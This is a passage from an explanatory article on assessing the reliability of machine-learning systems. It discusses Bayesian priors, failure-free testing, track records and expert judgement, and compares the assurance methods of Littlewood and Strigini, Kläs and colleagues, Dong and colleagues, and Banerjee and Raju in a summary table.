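The number of tests in the first row is much lower than the earlier figure of 30,000, mainly because the row considers only two possible failure rates, ten times apart. If the worse rate is 1 in 5,000, the number required from even odds is close to 30,000 again. An assessor who relied on the 830 tests in the first row would learn very little about whether the failure rate is 1 in 5,000, since the tests would reduce the probability of that rate only from 10% to 9.3%.

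A failure during testing is ten times as likely with the 1-in-1,000 system as with the 1-in-10,000 system, so it takes about 2,560 further successes to offset the evidence from one failure.

Starting from 90% is also dangerous if that figure is wrong. A system that fails 1 time in 1,000 has a 44% chance of passing 830 tests. If the evidence about the data were worthless and the starting odds were even, the chance that the system fails this often would be 32% after it passed those tests, not 5%. With fewer tests, the conclusion depends more on the assessor's opinion of the data.

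The calculation also assumes that the test is equally informative whatever the assessor found in the data. If the training and test data came from the same collection, they could share gaps, and the assessor would count the same evidence twice. Test data from an independent source, such as another hospital, reduce this risk.

### What could justify 90% confidence?

A track record is the most straightforward justification. Suppose that developers have built n earlier systems to the same data requirements and that every one proved acceptable. Littlewood and Strigini give the chance that the next will be acceptable, for someone who began with no opinion about how often the method works:

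(n + 1) / (n + 2)

With no earlier systems this is 50%, and after eight successes it is 90%. With one failure, reaching 90% takes 17 successes out of 18 systems.

To count eight systems as successes, someone has to establish that each failed no more than 1 time in 10,000. At 30,000 tests each, that takes 240,000 tests and saves 2,440 on the ninth system. This makes sense only if the evidence comes from years of ordinary use, or if many later systems will benefit.

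The earlier systems also have to resemble the new one. Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software products, and ask whether experience with automatic landing provides much evidence about another flight-control system. The same doubt applies if a hospital wants to use the record of eight chest X-ray programs to support a program for brain scans.

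A controlled study of the data requirement could also provide the figure. For a pass to raise an assessor's confidence that a system is acceptable from 50% to 90%, acceptable systems would have to pass nine times as often as unacceptable ones. If 95% of acceptable systems passed, at most about 10.6% of unacceptable ones could. No published data requirement discussed here has been shown to achieve such a ratio.

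That leaves expert judgement. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, examine what follows when an expert is confident, but not certain, of a claim about reliability. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that a system fails no more than 1 time in 10,000, and says nothing about the other 10%. In the worst case, the system then fails every time, and the overall chance of failure on the next input is

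0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.10

A few tests would rule out a system that always fails, but the example shows how much depends on what the expert believes about the remaining 10%. The two-rate calculation relied on an assumption about that 10%.

Safety engineers have long been wary of predicting reliability from measurements of the development process. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that declined to give guidance on such predictions because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". In *Software Reliability and Dependability*, Littlewood and Strigini include more rigorous use of this kind of evidence among their research priorities.

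### Methods for combining the evidence

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining a good development record with a long failure-free test justifies more confidence than either alone, but is not "a dramatic improvement". A modest record gives a modest prior, which a test of practical length can raise only by a limited amount. Bloomfield and colleagues' template, which treats the adequacy of the data as part of the prior, has the same limit.

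Kläs and colleagues avoid using a prior. Their assurance case has two branches. In one, developers use evidence about how they built the model to argue that they have reduced faults as far as is reasonably practicable. In the other, they use only evidence from the specification, testing and operation to show that the failure rate meets a numerical target. Good training data may help the system meet the target, but they do not count as evidence that it has.

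The numerical branch adjusts the permitted failure rate to find the rate that testing must demonstrate. The stop-sign component is permitted a failure rate of 0.2%. Kläs and colleagues assume that it always fails outside its operating domain, for instance when drivers cross from Germany into France. If 0.05% of its use is outside the domain, the test has to demonstrate a failure rate of about 0.15%. A monitor that catches 30% of the failures during use raises this to 0.21%, and wrong labels on 0.1% of the test images lower it to 0.11%. Developers can estimate most of these figures, although the share of use outside the domain depends partly on expert opinion. Kläs and colleagues calculate the effect of wrong labels in detail but leave biased and incomplete test data to later work.

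Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, look for a better-founded prior in the finished model. Their method divides the possible inputs into small regions and estimates two things for each: how often users will supply an input from that region, and how often the model misclassifies inputs there. The overall failure rate is

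sum over all regions of (chance of an input from the region × share of the region misclassified)

Some members of the team had earlier extended Kalra and Paddock's analysis so that an assessor could include prior knowledge, but they had not said where to get that knowledge. The new method gets it from robustness tests, which measure whether small changes to an input alter the system's output. Data quality still matters, because the team needs representative data to estimate how often each kind of input occurs.

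Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, give training data a more direct role. They rate a system's datasets, hardware and models, and use the ratings as priors for the risk that each contributes. They update these priors during use whenever the system's behaviour differs from predictions. They do not claim that behaviour alone can show which of the three caused a problem. Their mathematical guarantees depend on stated assumptions, and a poor rating scale would still produce poor initial priors.

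| Method | How evidence about training data counts | How the quality of test data counts | What the assessor must justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Littlewood and Strigini | As part of the prior, if earlier systems built the same way succeeded | The test must represent real use | That the earlier systems are similar enough |
| Kläs and colleagues | As evidence of careful development, with no numerical credit | Label errors reduce the failure rate that the test may show | The label error rate and the share of use outside the domain |
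| Dong and colleagues | Only through tests of the trained model | The data must show how often each kind of input occurs | The estimated pattern of use |
| Banerjee and Raju | Directly, through a rating of the dataset | Observations during use update the rating | The rating scale |

For most systems today, Kläs and colleagues' budget is the safest choice, because it gives no numerical credit for training data whose effect nobody has measured. A manufacturer that has sold many similar systems and recorded their failures could reasonably use Littlewood and Strigini's approach to argue for a shorter test. A developer building the first system of its kind has no such record and should plan for the full number of tests.
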